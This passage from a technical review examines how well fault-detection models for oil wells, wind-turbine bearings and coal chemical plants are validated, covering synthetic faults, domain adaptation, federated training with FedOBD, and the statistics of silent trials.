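The 20 results behind each average also come from only five events. Four similar algorithms tested on the same event tend to succeed or fail together, so the evidence is closer to five observations than 20, and the significance test probably overstates its strength. The benchmark holds out events rather than wells, so if two of the five water increases occurred in one well, a model could have trained on the well it was tested on. The healthy windows come only from the hours before an event. The experiment used none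 of the 597 recordings of normal operation, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a well where nothing is wrong.

The thesis's second experiment used only real data. Each detector learned from the first 60% of the healthy period before an event, then classified the rest of that period and the event. Over 36 events of several kinds, the best method, isolation forest, classified 73% of windows correctly and was the only one of five detectors clearly better than the dummy. Learning from healthy data alone therefore helped somewhat in these wells, but the detectors were far from accurate enough to run unattended.

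Version 2.0.0 covers 42 wells instead of 21 and adds a ninth event, hydrate in the service line, with 57 real cases and 150 simulated ones. Vargas and colleagues published it without any model results, and they warn that scores from different versions may not be comparable. The number of real scaling cases has grown to 36, so researchers could train on a handful, add the ten drawn ones and still have about 30 for testing. But the number of real cases of the water increase has fallen from five to four.

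### Synthetic bearing faults on real wind turbines

Wang, Taal and Fink (2021), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis*, tested synthetic faults on bearings from wind-turbine generators in service. Instead of using a detailed simulator, they took real healthy recordings and added the pulses that a damaged bearing produces, at a rate set by where the damage is:

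synthetic fault = healthy recording + β × pulse signal

β was drawn at random between 0.25 and 2, so some synthetic faults were faint and others strong. Because each one starts from a real recording, it keeps the background vibration of the machine around the bearing.

The next step was adversarial domain adaptation, adjusted for real data that come mostly from healthy machines. Wang and colleagues gave the domain classifier the model's current predicted diagnosis along with the features, so that it compared synthetic outer-ring faults mainly with real recordings that the model classifies as outer-ring faults. They also blended the features of random pairs of recordings so that the few real faults influenced more of the training.

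The first experiment used CWRU recordings to measure how much accuracy fell when one fault was made scarce in the unlabelled real data. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the recall on each condition.

| Unlabelled real data | No adaptation | Ordinary adversarial training | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions equally common | 59.6% | 82.6% | Not reported |
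| Rolling-element fault cut to 1% of its former number | 59.6% | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| Healthy 1,200, outer race 120, inner race 60, rolling element 12 | 59.6% | 72.6% | 82.3% |

This partly tests the mathematical argument against aligning simulated faults with mostly healthy data. Ordinary alignment lost much of its benefit as faults became scarce, although it still beat no adaptation. But every fault had at least 12 real recordings, and Wang and colleagues did not test alignment with no real fault recordings, which should, by that argument, cause the worst damage.

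The turbine recordings came from a monitoring service that had briefly recorded vibration twice a day for three to five years. Experts labelled them using the vibration trends, records of bearing replacements and customers' reports. The network had to classify bearings as healthy, defective in the inner ring or defective in the outer ring, so guessing would give 33% accuracy.

| Method | Balanced accuracy on turbines |
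|---|---|
| Synthetic faults, no adaptation | 60.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 64.5% |
| Domain classifier also sees the diagnosis | 68.3% |
| The same, with blended features | 70.8% |

The ten-point gain on faults that developed in the field is useful, and it required no labelled real faults. But the model is still far from being a working alarm. Averaged across conditions, it misdiagnosed nearly three in ten recordings, and the study does not report the false-alarm rate or the recall on inner-ring defects, the rarest class. Faults were also far more common in the data than in a normal fleet, with 2,990 recordings of outer-ring defects, 192 of inner-ring defects and only 1,643 of healthy bearings. The adaptation needs recordings of real faults, though not their labels, and a fleet whose bearings are nearly all healthy would supply far fewer of them.

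### Federated training across real plants

Three federated studies of faults used data from working plants. *FedIFL* provides the strongest historical evidence because it was tested on real faults in steel-line motors at a factory outside the federation. The pump study by Guo and colleagues provides weaker evidence because it has no test outside the federation. The federated wind-turbine model of Erturk and colleagues predicts performance, not faults.

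The third study, *Efficient Training of Large-scale Industrial Fault Diagnostic Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is the only one that describes a federation in regular use. ENN Group, a Chinese energy company, has used FedOBD since February 2022 to train a fault model for two coal chemical plants in different cities. The model has 29 million parameters, and the plants and the server share a company network that allows federated training at most 2 megabytes a second. With ordinary averaging, one update of the model took about 52 hours, which is the problem FedOBD solves.

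FedOBD shortens this by sending only part of the model:

1. It divides the network into blocks of consecutive layers.
2. After local training, each plant measures how much each block has changed since the last shared model, relative to the block's size.
3. The plant ranks the blocks, keeps those that changed most until it reaches a size limit, and sends a compressed version of the changes.
4. The server fills in the missing blocks from the previous shared model and averages as in FedAvg.

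The server does the same when it sends the model back. Near the end of training, the plants switch to more frequent averaging to fine-tune the result.

| Measure | Previous system (FedAvg) | FedOBD |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent per model update | 368 gigabytes | 104 gigabytes |
| Time per model update | About 52 hours | About 14.5 hours |
| F1 on test data | 85.52% | 85.02% |

The time saving is large and easy to verify, since sending 104 gigabytes at 2 megabytes a second takes about 14.5 hours. The evidence on faults is much weaker. The model diagnoses two major types of fault, but Chen and colleagues report only one overall F1 score, with no recall for either type and no results on rare faults. They do not compare the shared model with one trained by a single plant, so it is unclear from the deployment whether either plant learned about a fault from the other. The FedAvg F1 score used for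 comparison dates from 2021, so the two scores also come from different periods. Before deployment, the team compared FedOBD with other methods on photographs and written reviews, split evenly among ten sites, rather than on machine data.

Block selection could affect how well the model detects rare faults. If one plant's few fault recordings change a block only slightly, that block may fall below the cut-off and not be sent to the server, and the overall F1 score would barely reflect the loss. But a fault that the model gets badly wrong can cause large changes, which would make the block more likely to be sent. Comparing recall on each fault with and without block selection would show the effect.

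The paper acknowledges that the model's performance can decline after deployment if new kinds of fault appear or new machines change the data. Faster updates help with new faults only if somebody recognises and labels them.

### Failures caught before or during service

The studies of oil wells, wind turbines, steel-line motors, pumps and coal chemical plants compare average scores on recordings of faults that had already happened. None reports finding a model failure before deployment that ordinary testing would have missed. Evidence of this would require a model that had passed a normal test on held-out recordings, a simulated or federated test that exposed a fault the model missed, and a real occurrence of that fault to confirm the result. None describes a silent trial either. ENN's model is in use, but Chen and colleagues do not say how many faults it has caught or missed.

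Two results from outside working plants come close to this kind of evidence. Splitting laboratory data to prevent leakage between training and test sets exposed weak bearing models that had passed under ordinary splits, but this involved no simulation. In the paired robot trials, the Google DeepMind team found unsafe behaviour in its simulator and then reproduced it on hardware, though in staged scenes.

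A silent trial would fill much of the gap. It could reveal within a week that a detector raises too many false alarms, but confirming that it rarely misses faults would take years. Suppose a company monitors 300 motors, and each develops a certain fault once in 20 years on average. The company would then see about 15 such faults a year. If the detector caught all of the first 30, after about two years, the company could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 10%. At one window a minute, the same motors produce 432,000 windows a day, so a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 43 false alarms on the first day.

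Companies also claim to have found problems in digital twins before building anything, as Siemens, NVIDIA and PepsiCo did in 2026. How relevant these claims are to rare failures depends first on what the companies counted. A conveyor that is too slow or a robot that can't reach a pallet is a design problem. Finding it in a digital twin saves money but doesn't test whether a fault detector works. The claims are relevant to learned models only if a model was running inside the twin and the company counted the model's mistakes.

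If a company gives the percentage of problems it found in the twin, that figure also depends on the total number of problems. If engineers find 45 in the twin and five more appear after construction, they found 90% of the known problems. Before construction, nobody can know about the other five, so a percentage announced then can only be an estimate or a share of a list drawn up beforehand, which leaves out the failures nobody foresaw.
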